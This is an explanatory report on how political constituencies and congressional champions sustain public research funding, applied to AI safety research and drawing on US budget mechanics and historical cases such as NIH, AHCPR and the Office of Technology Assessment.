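# Building political constituencies to sustain public funding of AI safety research

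## How governments decide what research to pay for

Public research funding is tax money that a government gives to scientists, mostly through agencies that run grant competitions. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main funder of university research outside medicine, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) handles measurement and technical standards. Congress sets both agencies' budgets each year, so a research field has to win its funding repeatedly. Scientific merit may be enough to win a first grant programme, but the programme can disappear two budgets later if money is tight and no university, company or legislator objects.

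AI safety research, which covers work on making AI systems reliable, controllable and understandable and on measuring their dangers, is a young field, and its public funding can be insecure. According to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey from 2023, one early grant programme at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was announced with $10 million for that year and $10 million for 2024. A quarter of the total came from a private foundation, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Neither NSF nor Congress was obliged to fund a third year.

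Research fields that keep their public funding tend to have organised groups that ask for it every year and legislators or officials who use their influence to defend it. Whether AI safety research can gain similar support depends partly on who already funds it and partly on how governments set their budgets.

### Who pays for AI safety research now

Companies, philanthropists and governments all fund AI safety research, but no one has a good estimate of each group's share. AI companies' spending is the hardest to estimate. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that outsiders cannot work out the ratio of safety to capabilities research from published papers, because companies publish a good deal of their safety work but little of the research that makes their best models more capable. The 2023 survey instead estimated the size of each company's safety team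 (between 5 and 40 people), multiplied it by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover overheads, which gave a total of about $32 million a year for four companies.

The figure is certainly far higher now. *Safety Spending at Scale* gives the only breakdown of 2025 funding by type of funder, but it is a machine-compiled wiki page, so its ranges may be unreliable. Its estimate for philanthropy looks much too low. The donor-by-donor figures for 2025 in the *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $550 million, including $400 million from Coefficient Giving. The table shows how the shares change when the bulletin's total replaces the wiki's.

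| Payer | 2025 estimate in *Safety Spending at Scale* | Share, at midpoints | Share, with the bulletin's total for philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | $400–700 million | 56% | 41% |
| Philanthropy | $150–250 million | 21% | 42% |
| Governments | $100–200 million | 15% | 11% |
| Universities | $50–100 million | 8% | 6% |

The last column is probably more accurate, though it overstates philanthropic funding somewhat because the bulletin counts some grants twice and includes money for policy work and training as well as research. Governments supply between a tenth and a sixth of the funding on either estimate. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the table unless the two count different programmes as "safety".

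Official accounts cannot settle the matter. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP, 2024), a think tank that favours more federal spending on AI, put all federal AI research and development at roughly $3 billion a year across more than 200 programmes. It complained that agencies have no standard way of reporting this spending.

These sums are small next to private investment in generative AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives that investment as $33.9 billion in 2024, some 25 to 35 times the totals behind the table. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that AI companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight. The companies also give little to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up with several philanthropies, is worth a little over $10 million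 and has funded two rounds of grants.

Philanthropy is growing fastest. The bulletin's forecasts for 2026 total nearly $1.8 billion, including $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. More may follow. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI fortunes would add about $40 billion a year to American giving of every kind if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic had listed its shares by late November.

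Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the field's main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, and that a crash in AI valuations would therefore hit company and philanthropic budgets together. One of the people Chen consulted thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of an 80 per cent fall within two years. Another replied that safety funding might matter much less after such a crash, which is a fair point if the crash came because AI had stalled, but less so if it had another cause. Tax revenue also rises and falls, but on a different cycle from AI valuations.

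### The economic case for public money

Whoever pays for research keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose five AI companies all risk the same kind of accident, and a $10 million study would save each of them $4 million in losses. Together they would save $20 million, so the study is worth doing. But no single company will fund it, because it would spend $10 million to save $4 million, and the other four could use the published result for free. Markets therefore don't fund projects that cost more than the payer would gain but less than everyone would gain together. That range is wider if the accidents also hurt people outside the industry. Economists call the benefits that go to others "spillovers", and the argument has been standard since Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow set it out around 1960.

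*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that AI safety research meets the conditions under which markets underfund research: large spillovers, heavy costs before any results appear, and a race for market share that skews what companies choose to study. Exploratory work probably suffers most. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025), written for the Computing Research Association, reaches a similar view and sees little reason to expect the market to pay for ideas that are hard to sell. On safety in particular, it adds that researchers need access to the systems a large company's models run on to test those models independently, and the company has little incentive to give that access to potential competitors.

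Computing researchers would receive much of the money they ask for, so their conclusion is unsurprising. Their best evidence is that NSF grants supported Andrew Barto's work on reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), a technique every major AI company now uses. This spillover is real and very large, but it took decades, and one success chosen in hindsight cannot show what the average grant returns.

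Two objections limit the argument. First, companies pay for safety research when it improves what they sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came out of company research and made chatbots far more useful. The case for public money is therefore strongest for research that wouldn't improve a product. Second, an insurer could also buy research collectively. Trout proposes that lawmakers require the leading developers to insure against catastrophe, preferably through one mutual insurer that they own jointly. Because this insurer would bear all its members' losses, it would have a reason to pay for research that no member would buy alone. No such insurer exists for AI, so for now the proposal is an option to consider alongside public grants, not a replacement for them.

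The spillover argument applies to almost any basic science, including fusion, soil chemistry and quantum computing. It is a reason for governments to fund more research than the market would, but it doesn't identify which research, and in practice the budget process decides which research gets funded.

### One dollar through the American budget

We can follow a dollar through fiscal year 2026, which began on October 1, 2025, to a university grant for testing AI systems.

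A US research budget starts as an agency's proposal to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that assembles the president's request to Congress. The request has no legal force. For 2026 President Trump asked for cuts of between 24 and 57 per cent at the science agencies, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and Congress refused most of them. NASA got $24.4 billion against a request of $18.8 billion, and economic development assistance, which the request would have abolished, got $400 million. Federal Budget IQ had predicted this because it expected Congress to keep programmes with support in both parties. The outcome fits that explanation, though one year's budget cannot prove it.

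The authorising committees act next. For most civilian science, these are the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee. They write authorisations, which are laws that create a programme and set the sum it may receive but do not provide the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is the standard cautionary example. It authorised large increases for several science agencies, but SCSP found two years later that Congress had not funded many of them at the promised levels.

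Programmes can also receive money without full authorisation, so an authorisation is worth less to advocates than the funding itself. Taufer and colleagues complained in 2025 that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give academics computing power. The 2026 budget still put $30 million into its pilot. In the same bill, Congress asked NASA to keep spending at least 3.2 per cent of its outside research budget on small businesses, even though the law authorising those awards had lapsed.

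The other half is the appropriation, the law that provides the money, normally for one year. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber divide the total. The subcommittee for commerce, justice and science covers NSF and NIST, and had about $78 billion for 2026. NSF received $8.75 billion of that and NIST $1.85 billion. The rest went to NASA, weather forecasting, the Justice Department and others. Because the subcommittee works under a fixed ceiling, extra money for AI safety research has to come from another program in the same bill, which usually has its own defenders. A supporter on the subcommittee therefore helps a field more than general goodwill in Congress does. The House passed the final 2026 bill by 397 votes to 28 on January 8, 2026, and the Senate passed it by 82 to 15 a week later, more than three months into the fiscal year it funded.

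### Report language, floors and ceilings

Appropriations laws are often vague about how an agency should divide its money. Congress may give NSF one large sum for "research" and let the agency's leaders divide it, according to the *Advocacy Handbook for Social & Behavioral Science Researchers* (2025) from COSSA, which represents social scientists in Washington. The committee text that accompanies an appropriation, called report language, tells the agency in more detail how to split the money. COSSA notes that report language is not legally binding but that agencies tend to follow it. They have a clear reason to do so, because the people who wrote it will also write next year's budget.

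The wording of a spending instruction determines whether an agency can comply without spending the money. For 2026, Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million to expanding that work through CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST must spend at least $55 million on its AI work to satisfy the first instruction, but it can satisfy the second by spending any amount from zero to $10 million.

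A floor also protects only the work its wording covers. NIST could comply by spending all $55 million on AI measurement of interest to manufacturers and none on safety research. Congress gave stronger protection to the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, whose centres advise small manufacturers. It provided $175 million, directed at least 85 per cent of that straight to the centres, and forbade any reduction in their number, which would leave officials who disliked the programme little room to shrink it.

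The agency then writes a spending plan. Under the 2026 bill, each agency had 45 days from enactment to send its plan to the appropriators, who wanted to read the plans before deciding on 2027 funding. Federal Budget IQ adds that agencies could not cut or redirect money for any programme named in the report without the committees' approval, so being named is valuable in itself. Congress asked NSF to divide the money fairly among its research directorates and otherwise left the choices to the agency. NSF officials decide whether to issue a call for proposals on AI safety. If they do, outside scientists review the proposals and a university receives the grant. The spending plan was due in March at the earliest, five months into the fiscal year, so the grant may well arrive in the next one.

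### What a continuing resolution does to a new programme

When Congress misses its funding deadline, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running, usually at last year's level. Established programmes can tolerate this, but a new one may never start, because the usual terms forbid agencies to begin anything that had no money the year before. A safety research programme due to open with $20 million, for example, would open late under a three-month stopgap. If the stopgap lasted all year, the programme would get nothing, and its supporters would have to start again with a new request and perhaps a new subcommittee chair. A small existing programme that Congress meant to double would stay at its current size.

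Funding at last year's level also does not guarantee that an individual programme will keep its money. The level generally applies to whole accounts, such as NSF's money for research, and an agency has some freedom to move money within an account. Managers under pressure can cut a two-year-old programme to protect a thirty-year-old one. SCSP found that repeated stopgaps make it hard to track past spending on individual programmes, and harder still to plan the next year's.

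Stopgap budgets are not rare, and Congress funded all of fiscal 2025 through a continuing resolution. Federal Budget IQ notes that the commerce, justice and science accounts that year contained no earmarks, the sums that legislators direct to named recipients or local projects. In the regular 2026 bill, those earmarks came to more than $1.7 billion. A legislator who wants to help a laboratory at home may therefore have no bill to put the money in during a stopgap year.

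### Where ministers set the budget

In most parliamentary systems, the government decides in private before parliament votes. British ministers and the Treasury settle departmental budgets in spending reviews that usually cover several years, and the House of Commons then approves the result. Only the government may propose spending. Members of Parliament can vote to reduce a sum but not to increase it, and they last refused one in 1919. Some parliaments, especially those with minority governments, amend budgets more freely. In the British system, a research field mainly has to persuade the minister, the department's officials and the Treasury, who have far more influence than any backbencher. The government can start a new programme quickly, without waiting for an authorising law, as it did with the AI Security Institute. But a later minister can close a programme just as quickly, and there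 is no appropriations subcommittee to restore the money.

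## What a constituency for research is

A programme's constituency consists of the groups that would fight to keep it. A minister or subcommittee looking for savings has good reason to start with programmes that have no constituency. The groups in a constituency gain from the programme, know that they gain, and can act together to keep it. Aircraft makers and airlines meet all three conditions for research on metal fatigue. Passengers also gain from this research, but few of them know about it, and those who do have no organisation that would ask Congress to pay for it.

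Other kinds of support can be mistaken for a constituency. Public approval takes no effort, since someone can tell a pollster that government should fund AI safety research without ever mentioning it to a legislator. Members of a protest movement can act together, but they usually want a law or a ban and may not care about the size of next year's grant programme. Expert prestige probably helps less than experts expect. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) describes a study of how five American states adopted unemployment insurance. Wisconsin moved early partly because it had an experienced network of policy experts, but across the five states expert support achieved little without strong backing in the legislature.

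### Why small groups organise and large ones often don't

The standard account of who organises comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a $1 million lobbying campaign would secure a programme worth $100 million a year. If ten companies share the benefit equally, each gains $10 million, and any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If 100 million people share it, each gains $1. Together they still gain a hundred times the cost, but no individual has a reason to contribute, because one person's dollar makes no noticeable difference and that person benefits anyway if others pay.

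Even small groups tend to spend too little, because each member hopes the others will pay, and the largest member often pays more than its share. But small groups do organise. For example, 153 of 421 American trade associations in metal products had fewer than 20 members. Olson contrasted small groups with taxpayers, consumers and people who want peace, which are all enormous groups, none of which has a lobby to match its size.

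Large groups can organise if they offer something only members can get. American doctors joined their medical association largely for its journal and its help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Professors got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies, so their political association had much less to offer and never became as powerful.

### Who gains and who pays

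The political scientist James Q. Wilson also considered who bears the cost. His scheme, as set out in Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980), sorts policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. The table uses the names from Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

| Who gains | Who pays | Name | Example | Usual politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
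| A few | Many | Client politics | River and harbour works | Beneficiaries dominate and avoid attention |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Unions and employers arguing over labour rules | Repeated bargaining between organised sides |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Car safety laws | Politicians win by publicising an evil |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Social Security | Little conflict between groups, so ideology matters more |

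In principle, publicly funded research belongs in the last row, since taxpayers pay and the public gains, but in practice it often fits another. Grants make a few laboratories much better off, which brings research closer to client politics. When the money comes out of rival programmes in the same bill, research funding becomes interest-group politics. If researchers conclude that a product is useless or dangerous, its makers may lose a lot of money, which makes funding the research entrepreneurial politics.

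Gustavsson's main criticism is that the scheme gives different results depending on the starting point. Creating a safety research programme looks like a small benefit for everyone, because it has no grantees yet. Cutting the same programme five years later would take salaries away from particular people in particular towns.

### How a programme creates its own defenders

Political scientists call this change over time policy feedback. Pierson explains that public spending creates "spoils" that give recipients a reason to organise, and sometimes the money or access to do it. Pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War are a classic case. After Congress made the first pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand better ones. Wilson's *The Rise of the Bureaucratic State* recounts that Congress let veterans claim back payments in 1879, and in 1890 dropped the requirement that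 a disability come from military service. By 1891 the head of the pension office was calling it the largest executive bureau in the world.

Many programmes never develop a constituency. *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, by Patashnik and Zelizer, describes the Model Cities programme of the 1960s, which was meant to test intensive help for about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors widened it until 227 congressional districts were eligible, without increasing its total budget. Each place got too little money for people there to care about the programme, and a few years later the government merged it into another. The same could happen to a $20 million-a-year programme for AI safety research. Divided among 100 universities, it would give each $200,000 a year, enough for a researcher or two. Divided among ten, it would give each $2 million a year, and they could build laboratories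 that they would not want to lose, but fewer legislators would have a grantee in their district or state.

Policy feedback can also create opponents. Pierson cites the American regulatory laws of the early 1970s, which applied to many industries at once and so gave businesses that had lobbied separately a reason to lobby together.

### Will AI safety research lack defenders?

These theories suggest a pessimistic argument about AI safety research:

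1. Nearly everyone benefits from the research, so no group has an especially large stake in it.
2. Many of the people who will benefit are not yet born, and cannot vote or lobby.
3. When the research succeeds, an accident does not happen, and nobody can see that.
4. People who gain little, or do not know that they gain, do not organise.
5. A programme without organised defenders loses its money when budgets are tight.
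6. AI safety research will therefore have fewer defenders than its value would justify.

A benefit can reach the whole population and still matter a great deal to a few organised users. Almost everyone uses weather forecasts, but airlines, farmers and shipping companies depend on them far more than most people do and would quickly notice if they got worse. AI safety research might find such users among hospitals, banks and insurers, which need to know whether an AI system is reliable before they depend on it.

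Some individuals may also think their stake is very large. Olson pointed out that when people expect an enormous benefit from a cause, contributing can be worthwhile even if it only slightly raises the chance of success. He was writing about utopian movements, but the same reasoning applies to someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. That could explain why a small number of committed people give the field so much time and money. Olson also admitted that his theory explains little about philanthropic lobbies, whose members campaign on behalf of others. A foundation that can pay for a whole campaign does not need to wait for millions of contributors.

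The premise about future people is true, but much safety research is useful now, such as testing whether a model already on sale will help a criminal break into a bank. Delayed benefits do weaken support. The US government began collecting Social Security taxes in 1937 but did not plan to pay regular pensions until 1942. Patashnik and Zelizer report that the programme was losing ground to a rival scheme that paid out immediately. In 1939 Congress brought the first payments forward to 1940 and raised them. A research programme could similarly produce tests and tools that people can use within a year or two, alongside work that will take a decade.

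Defence is the obvious challenge to the premise about invisible success. A war prevented by deterrence is as hard to see as an accident prevented by research, yet governments spend heavily on deterrence. Contractors and military bases are part of the explanation. Wilson observed that bases stay open in many states because those states have powerful senators, but he argued that presidents, rather than the arms industry, decided total spending. The US Navy shrank from over 1,000 ships in 1955 to about 700 by the mid-1970s, and the Air Force from nearly 24,000 aircraft to fewer than 14,000, although companies would have liked to build more. On this account, fear of an identifiable enemy does the most to sustain total spending, and local interests affect where the money goes. Wilson was writing just after the Vietnam War, when the forces were shrinking anyway, so he may have underestimated the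 contractors' influence.

Weather forecasters can show their worth more easily than AI safety researchers can, because a storm arrives regardless of the forecast and everyone can compare the two. The closest equivalent in AI safety is probably a dangerous flaw that researchers find and a company fixes before release. Such a discovery helps the field politically only if someone publishes it.

The fourth premise describes the general public well, but it leaves out the people whose salaries the programme pays. Patashnik and Zelizer find that when benefits are spread thinly, the beneficiaries rarely become an effective force. Such programmes can still last if they pay the organisations that provide the service enough to make the funding worth defending. In research, those organisations are laboratories and universities.

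The fifth premise is too strong if it means that undefended programmes soon close. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that an American spending programme has about a 1 per cent chance of ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, around 90 of every 100 new programmes would last ten years, and many of those presumably have few supporters. But the estimate counts only programmes that ended, so it leaves out other losses, such as a budget that stays frozen while the programme's field grows tenfold.

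The general public is therefore unlikely to defend AI safety research year after year, and the field will have too few defenders until enough organisations depend on it for money or results.

### Two agencies with expert respect and weak constituencies

In 1995, soon after Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress, two research bodies that experts respected faced abolition, and only one survived.

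Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) in 1989 as the government's focal point for research on which medical treatments work, according to Jaggar's testimony to a House subcommittee, *Practice Guidelines* (1995). The agency also published guidelines for doctors, one of which concluded that most surgery for back pain was unnecessary. The surgeons' response nearly destroyed the agency, according to *Reinventing a Health Agency* (Government Executive, 1997).

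The surgeons had a lot to lose, because private insurers were likely to follow if Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, restricted an operation. According to Washington Monthly, many wrote to Congress to complain of bias, and one founded a non-profit organisation that lobbied against the whole agency. Their professional society attacked the experts' methods, and a maker of screws for spinal operations asked a court to block publication.

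Patients, insurers and taxpayers all stood to gain from fewer useless operations, and together they probably had more at stake than the surgeons. But few of them defended the agency. Patients did not know which operations they had been spared, and the insurers and health plans, which could have organised, did not take up its defence.

AHCPR reported that Congress gave it $125.3 million for fiscal 1996, down about a fifth from roughly $160 million the year before. The trade magazine Managed Care later exaggerated the cut, writing that Congress had halved the budget.

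The Office of Technology Assessment had no comparable enemy. Congress set it up in 1972 to advise its committees on science and technology, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. It cost about $22 million a year, around 1 per cent of the legislative branch's budget. The new majority had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and the office was an easy place to start. The House voted to keep a smaller version, the Senate refused, and the office closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but no longer funds it.

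It had trouble meeting the first condition. Committee members and their staff gained the most from it, but they could find other advisers, even if worse ones. Scientists and companies could read its reports for free, but few would lose money or a job when the reports stopped. Some legislators also complained that its studies took too long to help with votes.

A change of party control partly explains both cases. Patashnik and Zelizer note that programmes are more likely to end when a different party controls Congress from the one that created them. But the same Congress was generous to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. The National Academies' *Information Trading* (1997) names two Republican senators, Mark Hatfield and Nancy Kassebaum, who chaired the relevant committees and strongly supported the institutes. The comparison is rough, because the institutes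 were vastly larger and older, but it shows that hostility to public research in general cannot explain what happened to the smaller bodies.

AHCPR recovered by finding organised users. It stopped writing guidelines and offered to supply evidence to medical societies, health plans and groups of employers that bought insurance, so that they could write their own. *Managed Care* credits the recovery to the support health groups began to give the agency. According to *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (2003), Congress renewed the agency's mandate with overwhelming support in 1999. Congress also removed "policy" from its name. The renamed agency, AHRQ, requested $279 million for fiscal 2004.

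The agency won this support by giving up the work that had angered surgeons, and medical societies gained more control over what doctors were told. A public body that tests AI systems could face a similar choice. Companies would probably welcome better ways to measure their models, but they would have much less reason to defend the body if it published a finding that one of those models was unsafe.

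## Legislators who champion a research field

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had Hatfield and Kassebaum on its side in 1995. A legislator who repeatedly spends scarce influence to win or defend money for a field is its champion. Many legislators praise research, so it is safer to judge them by their conduct. A full champion does four things:

- asks for the money every year, including years when few people are paying attention
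- sits where Congress decides the sum, which for American research usually means an appropriations subcommittee
- accepts a cost, such as a quarrel with a president of the same party
- recruits a colleague who will carry on afterwards

A co-sponsor of a bill has done much less than a champion, because adding a name takes almost no effort and most research bills only authorise money without providing it. A senator who attacks technology companies may want fines or bans and have no interest in grants for AI safety research. A House member on the agriculture committee may give a sympathetic speech about AI risks but has little say over NIST's budget. In *Make Your Science Case Heard*, Bayer (2026) draws on 20 years as a congressional aide to warn scientists against asking members for things their committees cannot deliver.

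Mary Lasker, who lobbied for medical research from the 1940s to the 1980s, assumed early on that a bill naming $17 million was as good as having the money. In interviews published by Columbia University Libraries (2006), she called this naive. For a later bill on heart disease, she and her allies wanted a House sponsor who would control the funds. Jacob Javits had a similar bill but no influence, so they went to Frank Keefe, who had both a vote and some control over the budget.

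### Lasker, Hill and Fogarty

Just before the Second World War, NIH's budget was no more than $700,000 a year, while private foundations gave $4.7 million for medical research, according to the National Library of Medicine. Lasker had money from her husband Albert's advertising business, and her friend Florence Mahoney had married an heir to the Cox newspaper chain. Sampat suggests in *Taking Stock* that the two women turned to research funding because, unlike national health insurance, it could pass.

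The Laskers' first ally in Congress was Claude Pepper, a Florida senator facing re-election in 1944. Albert Lasker persuaded the Cox newspaper chain to support him, and that summer Pepper's staff asked the Laskers about hearings on the nation's health. Mary Lasker recalled in the Columbia University Libraries interviews that she told them to concentrate on medical research. Pepper lost his seat in 1950, but by then the lobby had allies with more control over money.

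From 1955, Lister Hill, an Alabama Democrat, chaired both the Senate committee that wrote health laws and the appropriations subcommittee that funded them. John Fogarty, a former bricklayer from Rhode Island, chaired the matching House appropriations subcommittee from 1949 to 1953 and from 1955 until he died in 1967.

Until 1949 only government officials testified on the health budget, and they defended whatever sum the White House had allowed them, Columbia University Libraries records Lasker explaining. She asked the subcommittees to hear outside witnesses as well. The National Library of Medicine's *Mary Lasker and the Growth of the National Institutes of Health* describes the routine that followed each year:

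1. Fogarty scolded officials for asking for too little.
2. He called eminent doctors whom Lasker had recruited, including the heart surgeon Michael DeBakey and the cancer researcher Sidney Farber. Mike Gorman, a journalist who worked for Lasker, coached the less famous witnesses to speak plainly and ask for large increases.
3. Fogarty wrote a report recommending more money, with help from Gorman and from NIH's own director, James Shannon.
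4. The Cox newspapers published editorials in favour.
5. Hill held similar hearings in the Senate and raised the figure again.

In 1961 the outside witnesses asked for $968 million. Hill got $835 million through the Senate, and the two chambers settled on $738 million, according to the Columbia University Libraries interviews. The witnesses came closer to getting their full request for fiscal 1959, which was $301 million by Lasker's account. Congress provided $291.8 million, according to NIH's *History of Congressional Appropriations, 1950–1959*.

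Lasker also gave modest sums to congressional allies in both parties. These could go far in a small state. She told the Columbia University Libraries interviewer that $8,000 from her and a friend was probably more than half of Edmund Muskie's campaign fund in Maine. But she described money as "just an introduction". Donors have reason to play down what their donations buy, though her account fits the amount of other work she did. She said of visiting legislators door to door that "if you don't get them in six minutes, you haven't got them", according to *Angel in Mink* (Haley, 2022), a biography published by a group that lobbies for NIH.

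Fogarty made political sacrifices for the cause. *John Edward Fogarty* (Munir, 2026) reports that in 1961 he publicly accused President Kennedy, a fellow Democrat, of a "devastating blow" to cancer research for trimming $60 million from NIH's budget. Lasker said in her Columbia University Libraries interview that he also gave up a Senate seat he was certain to win so that he could keep his subcommittee, but she admired him, and this report has no other evidence for the claim.

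Melvin Laird, a Wisconsin Republican who joined the subcommittee in 1957, became his closest ally despite belonging to the other party. The two even campaigned for each other, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Redefining the Federal Role in Public Health, Medical Research, and Education, 1949-1960*. Lasker remembered Laird "constantly making trouble" over the 1960 figure, so the alliance may have taken a few years to form.

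| Fiscal year | NIH budget | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | just under $3 million | Haley |
| 1950 | $53 million | NIH |
| 1952 | $57 million | NIH |
| 1956 | $99 million | NIH |
| 1957 | $178 million | NIH |
| 1959 | $292 million | NIH |
| 1961 | $460 million | National Library of Medicine |
| 1965 | $959 million | Sampat |
| 1967 | $1.24 billion | Munir |

Champions do not explain all of this growth. Wartime successes such as penicillin had made research popular, and federal spending on most sciences rose steeply in these years. Fogarty was also chairman when NIH's budget fell by 12 per cent in fiscal 1952, during the Korean War. The best evidence for his and Hill's influence is that Congress kept giving NIH more than presidents of both parties requested.

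### After Fogarty and Hill

Fogarty died in January 1967, Hill and Shannon retired in 1968, and Laird left the House in 1969 to run the Defense Department. Neither Fogarty nor Hill had arranged for a committed successor as subcommittee chairman. Daniel Flood, who took over Fogarty's subcommittee, had survived cancer but took little interest in medical research. Lasker recalled in the Columbia University Libraries interviews that in 1967 the House approved exactly what the president had requested. She called Hill's retirement "another disaster". Hill's successor on the Senate subcommittee, Warren Magnuson, did not begin one year's hearings until November and had still not reached the outside witnesses by about December 10.

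In 1969 Congress cut NIH's budget by $20 million, or less than 2 per cent, which was then the largest cut in its history. The budget kept growing after that, but more slowly. It had risen by about 20 per cent a year between 1950 and 1967, and *The writing on the wall* puts the average between 1970 and 1998 at about 9 per cent, some of which was inflation.

By the late 1960s, NIH had grantees across the country and disease charities that followed its budget closely, and they could pressure a reluctant chairman. When Flood proposed $605 million for cancer research in the 1970s, two fellow Democrats, Tip O'Neill and Edward Boland, warned him of trouble on the House floor, and he raised the figure to $660 million, according to Columbia University Libraries. A document held by the National Library of Medicine reports that a coalition of health groups wrote an alternative health budget every year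 during the Carter presidency.

Losing its champions therefore reduced NIH's growth, but a young field could lose much more. A $20 million cut would eliminate the hypothetical $20 million AI safety programme described earlier.

### Doubling the budget, 1998 to 2003

Thirty years later, NIH had new champions. John Porter, an Illinois Republican, chaired Fogarty's old subcommittee. Arlen Specter, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat, led its Senate counterpart, trading the chairmanship when control of the Senate changed. Universities, scientific societies and disease charities campaigned alongside them and placed poll-tested messages in newspapers across the country, according to *Doubling Down* (Sampat 2023).

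NIH's budget rose by 14 to 16 per cent a year, from $13.7 billion in fiscal 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003 (Sekar, 2024, *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*). Porter left Congress in January 2001, and Congress passed the last two of the five increases without him. Both parties had adopted a public target, which probably made it easier for his successor to secure those increases.

Then the NIH budget nearly stopped growing, and the agency lost 22 per cent of its purchasing power between 2003 and 2015, according to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*. Counted over five-year periods, the number of applicants for its main research grants rose from about 60,000 to nearly 90,000, while the number who won one stayed at about 27,500. Freeman and Van Reenen, in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found that the rapid rise and sudden slowdown caused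 serious problems for researchers' careers.

When an agency's budget stops growing, its spending on new grants can fall sharply. Suppose an agency spends everything on four-year grants and its budget grows by 15 per cent a year. About 30 per cent of each year's budget goes to new grants. If growth stops, the agency can fund new grants only with money from expiring ones, which it awarded when the budget was much smaller, so spending on new grants falls by about a third. Meanwhile, universities have hired people who expected the growth to continue. Sampat therefore prefers gradual increases to another rapid doubling. The same advice would suit a small field such as AI safety research, where a few new laboratories could absorb a large share of the money.

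Specter stayed in the Senate until 2011 and Harkin until 2015, so the loss of all three champions cannot explain the flat years. Specter helped win more than $10 billion for NIH in the 2009 economic stimulus. He was one of three Republican senators to vote for it, left his party soon afterwards and lost his seat the next year. But the stimulus was temporary, and in the regular budget even a determined subcommittee chair has to work under a fixed spending ceiling.

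Champions may be more effective at preventing cuts. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting NIH by about 40 per cent, but Congress gave it $400 million more than the year before. Munir credits Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Patty Murray, its senior Democrat. They also had a large constituency behind them, since NIH expected to support over 300,000 researchers at more than 2,800 institutions in fiscal 2025, according to Sekar.

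### Why legislators become champions

Local interest is probably the motive most likely to survive an election, because the next person to hold the seat will represent the same place. Laird took up the cause of medical research through doctors at the Marshfield Clinic in his home town, and the clinic would still be there for his successor. Bayer's list of what congressional offices consider begins with jobs in the district and includes local voters' involvement, press coverage and whether the member has supported the work before.

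Personal experience is a much less predictable motive. Specter had a brain tumour removed in 1993, before the doubling, but Flood's cancer did not make him a champion, and Fogarty said that nothing in his childhood had led him to medicine. Such a motive is also lost when the legislator leaves Congress. A senator who takes up AI safety research after reading about the dangers of AI may care a great deal, but a laboratory in the state would also give that senator's successor a reason to care.

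A committee position gives a legislator power over funding but not a reason to use it, as Magnuson's late hearings showed. The chance to gain a good reputation can be a reason. Sampat notes that Fogarty and Hill learned that medical research was popular, and both received special Lasker Awards in 1959. A successor can earn the same credit if voters still like the cause.

A strategy that relies on one party can outlast an individual legislator, but it may fail when the other party wins. O'Neill and Boland could tell Flood that his cancer figure wasn't generous enough for a Democrat, but that argument would have been useless with a Republican chairman. Bipartisan pairs such as Fogarty and Laird, or Specter and Harkin, give a field some protection against a change in party control.

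### Did politics steer the science?

Many NIH scientists welcomed the money Lasker won but disliked how she won it. They wanted to divide funds by scientific discipline and have other scientists judge proposals through peer review. Congress instead created institutes for particular diseases, which some scientists mocked as "disease-of-the-month-club" legislation. Other critics thought that prevention, efforts to stop smoking and research on accidents would save more lives than research on the diseases that frightened voters most.

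Congress sometimes went further and chose the project, which evidently produced both useful research and waste. It paid for a large drug trial that NIH scientists had not requested and considered premature, according to the National Library of Medicine's *From Bench to Bedside*. By 1980 researchers had found that the drug had serious side effects and helped few patients. But the library's *Cancer Wars* reports that Congress also directed $3 million to cancer chemotherapy in 1954 after hearing Farber testify, and that scientists had found about 30 cancer drugs by the 1980s.

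Lasker's witnesses also had interests of their own. Farber sat on an NIH advisory council and received NIH grants. The Harvard Crimson's *Farber Denies House Accusations of Bias* (1967) reports that when a House committee hinted at conflicts of interest that year, he replied that council members' applications got closer scrutiny than others'. Representative Lawrence Fountain, who had investigated NIH for several years, advised Fogarty not to seek big budget increases for NIH until the agency fixed its management. Sampat reports that Congress cut the budget in 1964 and that NIH responded with more rules and paperwork for researchers.

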